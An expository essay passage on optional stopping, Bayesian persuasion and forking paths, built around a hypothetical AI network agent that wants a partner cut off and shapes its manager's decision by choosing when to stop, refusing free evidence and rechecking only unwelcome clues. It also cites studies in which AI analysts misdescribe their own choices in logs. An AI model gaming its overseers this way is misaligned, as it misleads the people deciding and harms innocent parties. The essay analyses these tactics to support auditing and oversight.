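A wrong model is a much more practical danger. Suppose each log entry from the innocent partner with the unusual backup system has a one-half chance of looking suspicious. The agent's model includes only attackers, for whom the chance is three-quarters, and ordinary innocent partners, for whom it is a quarter. The surplus of suspicious entries from this partner is equally likely to rise or fall with each entry, so it will eventually reach any given level. If the agent keeps sampling, it is certain to cut the partner off.

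It would also probably reach the 0.9 threshold quickly, with about a 76% chance of doing so within the first 100 entries. At a threshold of 0.99, the chance is still about 62%, compared with less than half a percent for the innocent partners in the model. A high threshold protects well against errors due to chance, but it does little to prevent those caused by a bad model.

*Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) gives a similar example. A researcher compares two models, one in which an effect is small and positive and one in which it is small and negative, when there is actually no effect. The researcher samples until the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of a positive effect, or until there are 80 observations. The researcher reaches these odds twice as often as 10 to 1 odds for a negative effect, and could always reach them with unlimited data. Rouder blames the models rather than the stopping rule,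 because the posterior odds contain no useful information when both models are this wrong. That diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't help a partner whose connection depends on an agent that doesn't know its model is wrong.

A sensible agent might notice that neither of its hypotheses fits the evidence. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) considers someone who is deciding whether a coin lands heads half or three-quarters of the time. If the coin actually lands heads about 63% of the time, the evidence will keep shifting between the two hypotheses, and the person could wait until it favours the one they prefer. But they would have to stubbornly keep both hypotheses while the results fitted neither. The paper suggests putting half the prior probability on a fair coin and spreading the rest evenly over every possible frequency of heads. The company could do something similar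 by widening its description of innocent traffic to include unusual backup systems.

A wrong model can also hide an attack. In an example from *Bayes, E-values and Testing*, a coin lands heads 55% of the time, but the test compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 80% of the time. The evidence increasingly favors the fair coin, even though the actual coin is biased. An attacker who is subtler than the one the agent modeled could likewise look more innocent as entries accumulate.

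The agent could also go wrong by fitting its attack hypothesis to the evidence. When *Bayes, E-values and Testing* replaced the fixed alternative with whichever bias best fitted the tosses so far, the share of fair coins that reached a ratio of 20 rose from 4.2% to 22.5%. Kerridge's argument no longer works because each record now has its own fitted hypothesis, so the records' probabilities under "attack" can add up to more than 1.

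### Priors that nobody believes

Rouder mainly argued that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. He was replying to psychologists who had shown that it changes how often researchers obtain Bayes factors of a given size. He thought the right question was whether odds of, say, 10 to 1 still mean what they should once a researcher has chosen when to stop.

To find out, he simulated 20,000 experiments in which there was no effect and 20,000 in which the effect was 0.4 standard deviations, with ten observations in each. He picked out the experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favor of no effect. Of these, 3,072 came from the first group and 858 from the second, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Statisticians call odds calibrated when they match the actual frequencies.

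Next, Rouder let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or it had 25 observations. About 58% of the experiments reached 10 to 1, and the odds were still calibrated. They were also calibrated when he drew the effect size at random from a standard normal distribution, which was also the prior he used to calculate the odds. They were calibrated even when he stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, although this raised the significance test's error rate to 11.5%.

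Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald accept these results but argue that they apply only to people who believe their priors. Rouder's simulated effects came from the same distribution as his prior. But many researchers use default priors, chosen for mathematical convenience or because software supplies them. A common default for the size of an effect is the Cauchy distribution, which gives substantial probability to huge values. In de Heide and Grünwald's example of a new fertilizer for corn that normally grows to two meters, this prior gives a chance of more than one in 20 that the average height will rise by six meters or more.

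They therefore repeated the test with an effect of fixed size. In their simulation, wheat grew to an average of 1 meter with the old fertilizer and 1.3 meters with the new one, and they analyzed the results with the Cauchy prior. With ten observations per experiment, the stated odds were slightly inaccurate. When they stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or at 25 observations, the stated odds were on average much higher than the actual ones. Other plausible effect sizes gave similar results. The likely reason is that a modest effect seldom produces odds of 10 to 1 in so few observations, so flukes make up a larger share of the experiments that reach those odds.

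De Heide and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians who were willing to use a standard default prior for coin tosses whether they would take a gamble that the prior favors. The gamble pays 11 cents if the coin almost always lands the same way and loses a dollar if it is very nearly fair. Most declined, even though the prior makes extreme biases far more probable than near-fairness.

Some default priors cause a more basic problem because they depend on the design of the experiment. A researcher who planned to use 40 pots of wheat but looks at the results after 23 has a different prior for each number and no obvious reason to prefer one. Rouder's test can't be run in such cases because it requires drawing the effects from a single prior.

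Rouder showed that the odds are right on average over effects drawn from the prior, while de Heide and Grünwald showed that they can be quite wrong for a particular effect that is possible under the prior. De Heide and Grünwald's result is more relevant to a company that takes its agent's prior from a software package, because the attackers the company faces may look nothing like typical draws from that prior.

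The limit on false triggers still holds when the agent has a bad prior about attackers. Kerridge's argument depends on the probabilities of the records under "attack" adding up to no more than 1, which is true for any hypothesis about attackers that the agent fixes in advance, however unrealistic. If the agent describes innocent traffic correctly, it will therefore cut off at most one innocent partner in 21. But it may miss many real attackers. If it caught only 100 of the 300 and cut off 33 innocent partners, about a quarter of its cut-offs would be mistakes, although it reported a probability of at least 0.9 each time.

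This protection is simplest when "innocent" means one exact thing, like a fair coin. But innocent partners differ from one another, so the agent also needs a prior for those differences. De Heide and Grünwald note that for broader hypotheses like this, default Bayes factors often fail to keep the false-trigger probability below the limit when researchers choose when to stop. Their example is a standard test comparing the rate of some outcome in two groups, where the null hypothesis says the rates are equal but doesn't specify the shared rate.

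## Stopping public research to win approval

So far the agent has gathered the evidence and acted on it. Now suppose the agent only investigates, and a manager decides what to do about the partner. The manager sees each result as soon as the agent does, and she knows the agent wants the partner cut off. Even so, the agent can get its way more often by choosing when to stop investigating.

### Influence without secrets

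The economists Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo modeled this situation in *A Theory of Influence* (2005), a working paper they later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007). They call the party who gathers evidence the leader and the party who acts on it the decision-maker. In one of their examples, the chair of a hiring committee can prolong a discussion by asking for another reference letter or end it by calling a vote. Everyone on the committee hears the same facts, but the chair decides when to stop gathering them. *Too much information?* (2008), a news release about the work, describes a drug company that must publish all its studies. If early trials find no short-term side effects, the company may release the drug without running follow-up trials first.

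The model has two possible truths, such as "attacker" and "innocent", and the leader and the decision-maker start with the same prior. The leader can generate as many signals as it likes, free of charge. Each signal has the same chance of pointing to the truth, somewhere between a half and one, and both parties see it immediately. After each signal, the leader continues or stops. Once it stops, the decision-maker takes whichever action she thinks best. The leader prefers one action regardless of the truth.

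Suppose the leader stops when the shared probability of an attack either climbs from the prior p to an upper level H or falls to a lower level L. The average posterior has to equal the prior, so if r is the chance of reaching H first, then r × H + (1 − r) × L = p. Rearranging gives:

r = (p − L) / (H − L)

When an inquiry ends at H, the partner is an attacker with probability H. The chance of reaching H first is therefore r × H / p for an attacker and r × (1 − H) / (1 − p) for an innocent partner.

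These formulas don't include the accuracy of the signals. More accurate signals end the inquiry sooner, but they don't change its chance of ending at H rather than L. This is exact only if the probability lands precisely on H or L, which Brocas and Carrillo assume.

In their numerical example, the prior is 1/2 and the decision-maker takes the leader's preferred action once the probability reaches 2/3. The leader continues the research until the probability reaches 2/3 or falls almost to zero. It succeeds three times in four, which is the limit p / q from the previous section. When the truth is unfavorable to the leader, the decision-maker still takes the leader's preferred action half the time. If 500 of 1,000 partners were attackers, the manager would cut off all 500 of them and 250 innocent partners.

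The manager isn't fooled in any of these cases, though she would have liked to know more. When she believes that the probability of an attack is 2/3, it is 2/3.

Brocas and Carrillo also give the decision-maker a compromise option. Suppose the manager can cut the partner off, restrict the connection or leave the partner alone. Cutting off an attacker or leaving an innocent partner alone is worth $150,000 to the company, and doing either to the wrong partner is worth nothing. A restriction is worth $100,000 either way. The manager cuts the partner off if the probability that the partner is an attacker is 2/3 or more, leaves the partner alone if it is below 1/3, and restricts the connection in between.

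The agent never stops between 1/3 and 2/3, because it can wait for one of the two boundaries without risking anything worse than a restriction. At 1/3 it can either stop and accept a restriction, or continue with an even chance of reaching 2/3 before the evidence clears the partner. It stops if it values a restriction more than half as much as a cut-off.

If the agent gambles, the manager's decisions are worth $112,500 on average, compared with $150,000 if she always learned the truth. If it stops at 1/3, they are worth only $100,000, the same as if she restricted every connection without any evidence. She still has no reason to refuse what the agent shows her, since it never makes her worse off on average.

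The agent's advantage depends on the manager having a threshold. If she reduced the partner's bandwidth in proportion to the probability of an attack, and the agent cared only about the size of the reduction, the agent would gain nothing from stopping early, because the average reduction would be the same under every stopping rule.

### Refusing free evidence

An agent that stops at 2/3 turns down free evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person deciding for themselves never has a reason to do this. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) goes through the proof and identifies a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Savage included one in his 1954 book.

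Without the new observation, a person has to choose one act and accept how it turns out under every possible result. With the observation, they can choose the best act for each result. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility in the cases where the observation gives result k. Then:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side takes the best act for each result and then sums, while the right side sums first and then takes the single best act. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the result, in which case the observation is useless but not harmful.

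At a probability of 0.9, the maintenance check in the earlier example was worth $45,000 to the company. But an agent rewarded for each cut-off is already certain of its reward at that point. If it runs the check, it has only a 70% chance of staying above the threshold. An agent at 0.89, however, has nothing to lose from another free check and might gain a cut-off.

Good's theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because it assumes that whoever sees the evidence also chooses the act, according to their own values. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual view that apparent exceptions to the principle involve a hidden drawback to learning. For this agent, the drawback is that the manager learns the result too. If the agent could look at the result without the manager ever seeing it or inferring anything from the fact that the agent looked, looking would do the agent no harm.

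### What the manager can read into a stop

Economists had long studied people who influence a decision by withholding what they know. A decision-maker can defend herself by assuming the worst. If the agent has a scan result and doesn't show it, she can infer that the partner passed. Brocas and Carrillo argue that she has no such defense against an agent that never ran the scan. The agent is either satisfied with the evidence so far or afraid of what might come next, and neither tells her anything new about the partner.

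This requires that the agent know no more than the manager. Suppose an engineer at the partner firm has told the agent that some maintenance was due that week. The agent then expects the maintenance check to favor the partner, so its choice not to run the check is itself a sign that the partner is innocent. This can't happen in the model, because the agent and the manager share every signal and the agent's decision to stop depends only on what the manager has already seen.

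Brocas and Carrillo extend their result to a leader who gathers evidence privately and then decides what to disclose. They draw on a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a skeptical decision-maker interprets every vague report in the way least favorable to the person making it. If the leader can prove its claims and the decision-maker knows what the leader wants, the leader gains nothing by withholding evidence, but it gains as much by choosing when to stop as it does when the research is public.

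The extension makes the strong assumption that the decision-maker has some idea of how many results the agent has. Otherwise she couldn't conclude that it is hiding a bad one. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) note that private and public research have the same outcome in their own model only if the decision-maker can observe how long the research lasted.

### A manager who can investigate

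Suppose the manager can pay $15,000 for an investigation that reveals the truth, and a correct decision is worth $150,000. If she investigates first, she gets $135,000 for certain. If she cuts the partner off when the probability of an attack is μ, she expects μ × $150,000. She will therefore investigate unless that probability is at least 0.9, when she cuts the partner off, or at most 0.1, when she leaves the partner alone.

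An agent that stopped at 2/3 would now trigger an investigation, which would clear every innocent partner, so the agent does better by continuing until 0.9. Its chance of getting a cut-off falls from 75% to about 56%, and an innocent partner's risk of being cut off falls from a half to a ninth. The manager's decisions are worth about $141,700 on average.

She never pays for an investigation, because by the time the agent stops, paying for one is no longer worthwhile, but the possibility that she could makes the agent search further. If an investigation cost more than half the value of a restriction, $50,000 in this example, it would never be worth paying for and the agent could ignore the possibility. The cheaper it is, the further the agent has to search, and if it were free, the agent would have no influence. According to USC, the economists' university, competition between sources of information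 also weakens the effect and can sometimes eliminate it.

### Designing the investigation

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow gave the persuader more power in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their main example, a prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full outcome. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 0.5. A complete investigation would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

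When this judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If any guilty defendants were acquitted, the prosecutor could incriminate them too, which would also make the evidence more convincing. When she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because stronger evidence would mean that the prosecutor had passed up some convictions. She therefore gains nothing from the investigation. She is right in 70% of cases, as she would be if she acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

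The prosecutor in this model has to choose the investigation in advance and stick to it, whereas Brocas and Carrillo's leader makes no promises and can only stop or continue. But Henry and Ottaviani show that when research costs almost nothing and delay does little harm, the ability to stop is worth as much to the persuader as the ability to design any investigation. The persuader always wants to continue below the threshold and stop on reaching it, so it would do this even without a promise.

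The result requires the decision-maker to wait until the persuader has finished. Suppose instead that listening takes effort and she can decide at any moment. If the persuader plans to stop at her point of indifference, she gains nothing by listening, so she decides at once and persuasion fails completely, as Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021) point out in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*. In their model, persuasion can also succeed if she expects to learn enough to make listening worthwhile. When listening takes little effort, the possible outcomes range from no persuasion, through something close to the prosecutor's 60%, to nearly full disclosure.

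### Who sets the standard

In most approval systems, research is expensive and the party seeking approval pays for it. Henry and Ottaviani study a firm that pays for public research on a drug and profits from approval whether or not the drug is good. The regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. The firm can give up at any time, so it decides how bad the evidence has to get before research ends. The approval standard depends on how the rules divide authority between the firm and the regulator.

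| Arrangement | What the regulator can do | Resulting approval standard | Rough historical parallel in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer authority | Accept or reject a single application | The regulator's break-even point | After 1905, when a doctors' council screened drugs but could not demand more research |
| No commitment | Ask for more evidence whenever it isn't satisfied | The highest of the three | After a 1938 law required safety data before marketing |
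| Evaluator commitment | Announce a standard in advance and keep to it | Between the other two | After the 1962 reforms that followed the thalidomide disaster |

Under informer authority, the firm effectively sets the standard by applying as soon as the regulator would rather approve than reject, just as the leader stops at the manager's threshold. A regulator that can ask for more evidence will do so at that point, because it gets the results without paying for them. But a firm that expects this has less reason to continue after disappointing results, so it gives up sooner.

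A regulator that can commit takes this into account and promises to be somewhat more lenient. Both sides prefer the promise to no commitment, because the firm is more likely to win approval and the regulator gets more research.

When research is free, giving authority to the firm seems worse than giving it to the regulator. The firm never abandons a good drug, but it gets many bad ones approved, while a regulator in control would insist on learning the truth. Henry and Ottaviani find that giving authority to the firm is better when research is expensive enough or delay does enough harm.

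A simplified version of their model, with no penalty for delay, shows why. Suppose 300 of 1,000 drugs are good. Approving a good drug benefits patients by $1 million, approving a bad one harms them by the same amount, and the firm earns $500,000 from either approval. The regulator therefore breaks even when a drug has a 0.5 probability of being good. Suppose also that research is so expensive that a firm facing a standard of 0.5 gives up when the probability falls to 0.1. The same firm would give up at about 0.17 if the standard were 0.7, which is close to the best standard the regulator could commit to.

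| Outcome for 1,000 drugs | Firm has authority (standard 0.5) | Regulator commits to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Good drugs approved | 250 | 175 |
| Bad drugs approved | 250 | 75 |
| Good drugs abandoned | 50 | 125 |
| Net benefit to patients | $0 | $100 million |
| Firms' profit after research costs | $174 million | $48 million |
| Total | $174 million | $148 million |

The stricter standard keeps out most of the bad drugs but more than doubles the number of good ones that firms abandon. If research were free, the totals would be $300 million with the firm in charge and $450 million with the regulator in charge. A regulator that couldn't commit itself would do worst in this example because, with no cost of delay, it would always ask for more evidence, and no firm would start research.

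The case for leaving authority with the firm depends on counting the firm's profit as part of the public good. Patients gain nothing on average under that arrangement, whatever the research costs, because the regulator approves only at its break-even point. Counting profit makes sense for drug companies, whose income pays for future research among other things. It makes much less sense for the network agent, because the company gains nothing from satisfying the agent's wish to cut the partner off. So the company would have no reason on these grounds to let the agent decide when the evidence is good enough.

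### Standards that fall as evidence disappoints

Henry and Ottaviani's regulator commits to a single standard. In *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, McClellan (2022) asks what the regulator would do if it could commit to any rule, including one that changes with the results.

A fixed standard is wasteful when the firm is about to quit. In the example above, the firm quits when the probability that a drug is good falls to 0.17. If the regulator then lowered the standard from 0.7 to 0.6, the firm would continue until the probability fell to about 0.13. Of the roughly 750 drugs that firms would have abandoned, about 59 would now reach the lower standard, and about 35 of those would be good. The regulator still gains on average from these approvals, because 0.6 is above its break-even point. It loses nothing on the drugs that had already reached 0.7.

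McClellan shows that the best rule makes such reductions gradually. The standard stays fixed until the evidence is so poor that the firm would otherwise give up. After that, it falls just enough to keep the firm going each time the evidence reaches a new low. Because the standard depends on the worst point the evidence has reached so far, it never rises again, even if the results improve. When the evidence is bad enough, the regulator lets the firm quit.

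Under this rule, drugs approved after long research are more likely to be bad than drugs approved quickly. In the example, 30% of approvals at the original standard would be mistakes, compared with 40% at the lower standard. With a fixed standard, the error rate among approved drugs would not depend on how long the research took.

The best rule can differ if the firm already knows something about the drug, for example from animal studies that the regulator didn't see. The regulator may offer a fast track to firms that report high confidence. These firms start with a low standard for approval, but the standard jumps if their evidence falls to a certain level. A firm that is only pretending to be confident thinks its evidence is more likely to fall that far, so the offer is less attractive to it.

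Lowering the standard of evidence as results get worse encourages a researcher to continue, which helps only where the researcher would otherwise give up too soon. If its checks use almost no resources, the network agent has the opposite fault, because it already keeps looking after disappointing results. A threshold that fell with each new low would help it reach a cut-off on weaker evidence.

### When nobody counts the experiments

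In all these models, the decision-maker can see how much research took place. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, consider an agent that experiments in private and can hide any result it doesn't like. They find that the agent can still persuade the decision-maker if its signals are accurate enough and it presents enough favorable ones, even though it could keep trying until it had a favorable result to show.

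The cost of trying again helps to explain this. Suppose each scan costs the agent $1,000 and incriminates 90% of attackers but only 10% of innocent partners. Getting one incriminating scan of an innocent partner takes ten attempts on average, or $10,000. If a cut-off is worth $20,000 to the agent, it will pay this, so the manager learns little from a single incriminating scan. Three incriminating scans would cost an average of $30,000 for an innocent partner and about $3,300 for an attacker. An agent that knew the partner was innocent wouldn't try to produce them. The manager can therefore learn something from three incriminating scans, even though she doesn't know how many clean ones the agent threw away.

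The number of favorable scans she needs to see depends on how much the agent wants the cut-off. If the cut-off were worth $100,000 to the agent, it would again be worth paying for scans until three came out favorable, so she would have to ask for more. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that if the agent can present only a limited number of results, persuasion becomes impossible once the agent has too much at stake.

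Hidden experiments can even leave the decision-maker better informed. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) compare public and private research by a persuader who can also choose the design of each experiment. They consider only equilibria that couldn't be improved for one side without hurting the other, and find that the persuader succeeds less often with private research than with public research, while the decision-maker gets better information. Her decisions also improve as the persuader's stakes rise.

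A decision-maker can do better when she can't see the persuader's experiments, even though secrecy gives the persuader an extra way to cheat. If she sees every experiment, she has no grounds for rejecting evidence that only just reaches her break-even point, so the persuader can stop there. When the experiments are hidden, she has to allow for failed attempts, and the persuader must offer stronger evidence. Her suspicion gives her part of the benefit that Henry and Ottaviani's regulator gets by committing to a standard in advance. A company that can set a high threshold and hold to it can get the same benefit while seeing every experiment.

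## Choosing which lines of inquiry to continue

In the models above, research produces a single stream of results, and the agent only chooses when to end it. Real investigations branch into several lines of inquiry. The network agent decides which logs to read closely, which firms to ask and which odd results to check again, and it makes most of these decisions after seeing some of the evidence. A manager who sees every experiment the agent ran still doesn't see the ones it would have run if the early results had been different.

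### One test that could have been another

Suppose the company uses a significance test at the 0.05 level and fixes the amount of traffic in advance, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early. The agent has five measures of suspicious behavior, including failed log-ins, outgoing data and connections at night. It graphs all five, sees that the night connections look odd, and tests only those, getting a p-value of 0.03.

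If the five measures are independent, the most suspicious-looking one will be significant for 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, of innocent partners. The agent ran only one test and reported it, so it has no discarded result to disclose, even though a different month of traffic would have led it to test something else.

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes this situation and distinguishes it from fishing, which means running many tests and reporting the best one. Researchers criticized for having too many options often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis, but they might have run a different one on other data. A p-value is a probability over data that might have occurred, so it depends on how the researchers would have analyzed those data.

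One of their cases is a 2013 study by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink shirts. Gelman and Loken go through the choices behind this result:

- **Color.** Beall and Tracy combined red and pink. A pattern in only one of the colors would also have fitted their theory.
- **Days.** They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If many women had worn red in the first few days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have made that comparison instead and said they were following the literature.
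- **Sample.** The pattern appeared both in 100 volunteers recruited online and in 24 college students. If it had appeared in only one group, the difference in age could have explained why. If both groups had fallen just short of significance, it would have seemed reasonable to pool them or to recruit a third, which is optional stopping.

Three choices of color, two of comparison days and three of sample (either group or both) already allow 18 analyses. These overlap heavily, so the chance of at least one false positive is well below the 60% it would be for 18 independent tests, but still well above 5%.

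Beall and Tracy answered that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this and still reject the p-value. In a later exchange quoted in Gelman (2014), Beall and Tracy said that their attempt to replicate the finding had failed. This led them to suspect that the effect depended on the weather, and a new study with 209 participants supported the idea. They added that their two papers together reported all the data they had collected on the question. Gelman replied that this illustrated his point, since they had got different data and done different analyses. It is rare to see human researchers face the same choice of analysis twice and choose differently.

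Rubin extends his defense of repeated testing to forking paths, arguing that a researcher usually draws a conclusion only from the one test they ran. The defense again fails here because odd night connections and odd data transfers would each have permitted the same cut-off.

### Five sources and one confirmation

Now suppose the company requires one outside firm to confirm the attack. The agent asks up to five firms, one at a time, and stops at the first confirmation. Each firm reports an attack with probability 0.8 if there is one and 0.05 if there isn't, independently of the others.

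The agent again has a 22.6% chance of cutting off an innocent partner, because it has five chances of 5% each. This time, the file includes the unsuccessful attempts. The table covers 1,000 partners, of whom 300 are attackers.

| First confirmation | Likelihood ratio of the whole record | Probability of attack | Attackers cut off | Innocent partners cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 16 | 87% | 240 | 35 |
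| Second firm | 3.4 | 59% | 48 | 33 |
| Third firm | 0.71 | 23% | 10 | 32 |
| Fourth firm | 0.15 | 6% | 2 | 30 |
| Fifth firm | 0.03 | 1.3% | fewer than 1 | 29 |

A confirmation is 16 times as probable if the partner is attacking as if there is no attack. A denial is only 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21, times as probable. Four denials and one confirmation therefore have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.21⁴ × 16, or about 0.03, so the agent has met the company's requirement with a file that is strong evidence against an attack.

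A confirmation from the third firm or a later one does not outweigh the denials before it. Such confirmations account for about 90 of the 158 innocent partners the agent cuts off, but only 12 of the 300 attackers.

The weakness comes from applying the threshold only to the last source. Suppose the company instead required a likelihood ratio of at least 16 from all the reports combined, and the agent could still ask up to five firms and stop whenever it liked. A confirmation from the first firm would be enough, but with one denial the agent would need two confirmations, and with two denials, three. Under this rule, it would cut off about 5.3% of innocent partners and still catch 97% of attackers.

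If all five firms subscribe to the same threat bulletin, however, the four denials may count as little more than one, and the late confirmation would deserve more weight.

### Rechecking only the unwelcome clues

An agent can also bias a case file by correcting mistakes in it. Suppose that, of 100 clues, 50 really incriminate the partner and 50 really point to innocence. The agent misreads one in ten of each kind, so it takes five incriminating clues for exculpatory ones and five exculpatory clues for incriminating ones. The mistakes cancel out, and the agent's first count is 50–50.

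The agent then rechecks, without error, the 50 clues it had read as exculpatory. It finds that five are incriminating and reclassifies them, which leaves 55 incriminating clues and 45 exculpatory ones.

The agent's corrections are all true, and they reduce the number of errors in the file from ten to five. But the remaining five all count against the partner, so the file now gives a less accurate overall picture than it did before the corrections.

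If each clue is only 1.36 times as probable under the hypothesis it favors as under the other, a surplus of ten incriminating clues has a combined likelihood ratio of about 21. That is enough to raise the agent's credence from 0.3 to 0.9, although a correct reading of the evidence would have left it at 0.3.

The result is worse if the agent is no more careful the second time. If it misreads one in ten during the recheck, and each new reading replaces the old one, the expected count becomes 59–41.

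Gelman and Loken describe a similar case in a study of men's arm strength and their views on redistributing wealth. The predicted pattern was not significant among the American participants when the researchers used a questionnaire from the Danish part of the study. They then removed two questions that they found were unreliable in the United States, and the result became significant. The questionnaire was also unreliable in Argentina, but there the researchers remarked that the results had been consistent despite the noise. They disclosed all of this, and removing the two questions may well have been justified. But unreliability led them to re-examine the American result, while in Argentina it made the finding seem stronger.

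### What a complete log leaves out

For the five sources, a verifier needs only a complete log to weigh the evidence. The log includes the denials, so anyone who multiplies the likelihood ratios will see that a late confirmation is worth little.

The log has to include the rechecks that changed nothing. It would then show that the agent rechecked 50 exculpatory readings, found five errors, and rechecked no incriminating readings. A verifier could estimate that about five of the 50 incriminating readings are also wrong, which restores the 50–50 count, or could recheck a sample of them. If the log listed only the agent's final readings, the 55–45 count would look unbiased.

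This works because the pattern is visible across 100 clues, whereas a single scan has no pattern. Suppose a scan wrongly flags 10% of innocent partners, and the log contains one incriminating scan. That log could come from an agent that never repeats a scan or from one that repeats a scan once if the result is clean. The agent that never repeats has a 10% chance of getting an incriminating scan of an innocent partner. The agent that repeats clean scans has a 19% chance, if errors in the two scans are independent. The log is complete in both cases, but it doesn't include what the agent would have done after a clean result.

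The same is true of the five traffic measures. A verifier with the raw data could run the four tests the agent skipped. That would show whether the result depends on the choice of measure, but not whether the agent would have chosen another measure if the night connections had looked normal. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which uses AI agents to re-analyze published research, describes one study whose sample definition was the only one of several variants to give a significant result. It cautions that this doesn't establish selective reporting or intent, because researchers may have good reasons for a choice they didn't fully document.

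Real logs are also incomplete. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) compared the code and the written reports from 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams. The agents and teams were all investigating whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. The AI reports mentioned about 64% of the decisions in the code, and the human reports about 53%. Comparing many analyses of one question also reveals forks that no single log would. Seventeen decisions each came up in at least a quarter of the analyses, with substantial disagreement over what to choose.

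Access to the log makes it much easier for an auditor to detect things that did happen. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested an AI auditor on research by automated systems. The flaws it had to find included choosing which experiments to report by how well they scored on the test data. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the final paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

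Auditors can still miss a false figure when the true one is available to them. In a test in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), only three of six AI auditors noticed that a report had raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. The true value was in the log, but the dataset summary only pointed to the file containing it.

People have a related difficulty thinking of alternatives to the choices made in an analysis. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) gave 48 participants analyses by an AI agent. Participants who saw a single analysis with an extreme result rarely suggested specific alternatives, and they relied on it more than those who saw several analyses with different choices. A verifier who reads a log from start to finish is in the same position as the participants who saw a single analysis.

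An agent's own explanations also aren't enough to judge how its choices affected the result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked an OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna, to analyze survey data on immigration and support for welfare, and to lead with its most compelling finding. The model ran the same regression on six survey questions, which it described in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then picked the question about government responsibility for the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate". A careful reader would notice that the second remark undercuts the first, but couldn't work out from the log how much the choice had distorted the p-value.

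### Running the agent again

It is usually hard to know what a human analyst would have done after a different result. *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) concedes this and proposes calculating p-values conditional on the path the analyst actually took, so that the other paths no longer matter.

An AI agent can be easier to test because its operator can reset it and give it different data. To do this with the immigration analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues drew random subsets of 16 from the 46 countries and ran the model's original regression on each. They then gave the model, with its original instructions, 500 subsets whose p-value was no larger than the original 0.0123 and 500 whose p-value was larger. The model chose the same analysis for 79 of the first 500 subsets and 32 of the second 500.

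The corrected p-value is the original p-value multiplied by the probability of choosing the analysis when its result is favorable and divided by the overall probability of choosing it. The ratio of these probabilities was 2.42, so the p-value rose from 0.0123 to about 0.03. The finding was still significant, but the evidence was weaker than originally reported.

An example shows why the ratio is the right correction. Suppose an agent chooses an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the p-value the analysis would produce. If there is no real effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent chooses the analysis half the time on average. When p is below 0.05, the average rises to 97.5%. The ratio of these two rates is 0.975 / 0.5, or 1.95, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual rate of 1.95 × 5%, or 9.75%.

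The distortion can be much larger. On simulated data in which a job-training program had no effects, the same model reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets when asked for one compelling finding. The correction reduced the rate of false findings to about 5%. In 19 of the 99 cases, however, none of the repeat runs chose the original analysis, so there was no ratio to estimate. Replay works best when the instructions are narrow enough for the agent to face the same choice repeatedly. It also depends on the agent behaving similarly on smaller datasets and describing its analyses accurately.

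In a simpler version of this, the company could restore its agent to the moment before it stopped, replace the incriminating code scan with a clean one, and see whether the agent asks for another scan. The log must store enough to restart the agent from that moment. The experiments in *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) did this by saving the agent's state before each change.

### When adapting is good practice

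Much of this criticism seems to apply to ordinary, competent work. Detectives follow the leads that look promising, and physicians repeat a test when its result doesn't fit the symptoms. An investigator who ignored the findings so far would waste most of the budget.

Rechecking one side can even be the best use of limited effort. Suppose 90 of the 100 clues are really incriminating and ten are exculpatory, and the agent again misreads one in ten. It reads 82 as incriminating and 18 as exculpatory. Nine of the 18 are mistakes, but only one of the 82 is. By rechecking the 18, the agent fixes nine of its ten errors and moves the count from 82–18 to 91–9, close to the true 90–10.

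In the earlier example, both kinds of reading were equally likely to be wrong, so the agent had no such reason to recheck one kind more than the other. It could have rechecked 25 clues of each kind with the same effort and the same expected number of corrections, and the expected count would have stayed at 50–50. The agent should recheck readings because they are likely to be wrong, and it should apply that standard equally to readings it likes.

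Gelman and Loken defend adaptation too. They say they have learned too much from looking at data to plan most of their own projects in advance. They also sympathize with a researcher who admits that other data would have led to another paper and says, in effect, "we found what we found". But they say the researcher must then give up the p-value, because it is no longer true that chance alone would produce such a finding less than 5% of the time. The data can still count as evidence, but the analysis has to include all the relevant comparisons, not just the one that stood out.

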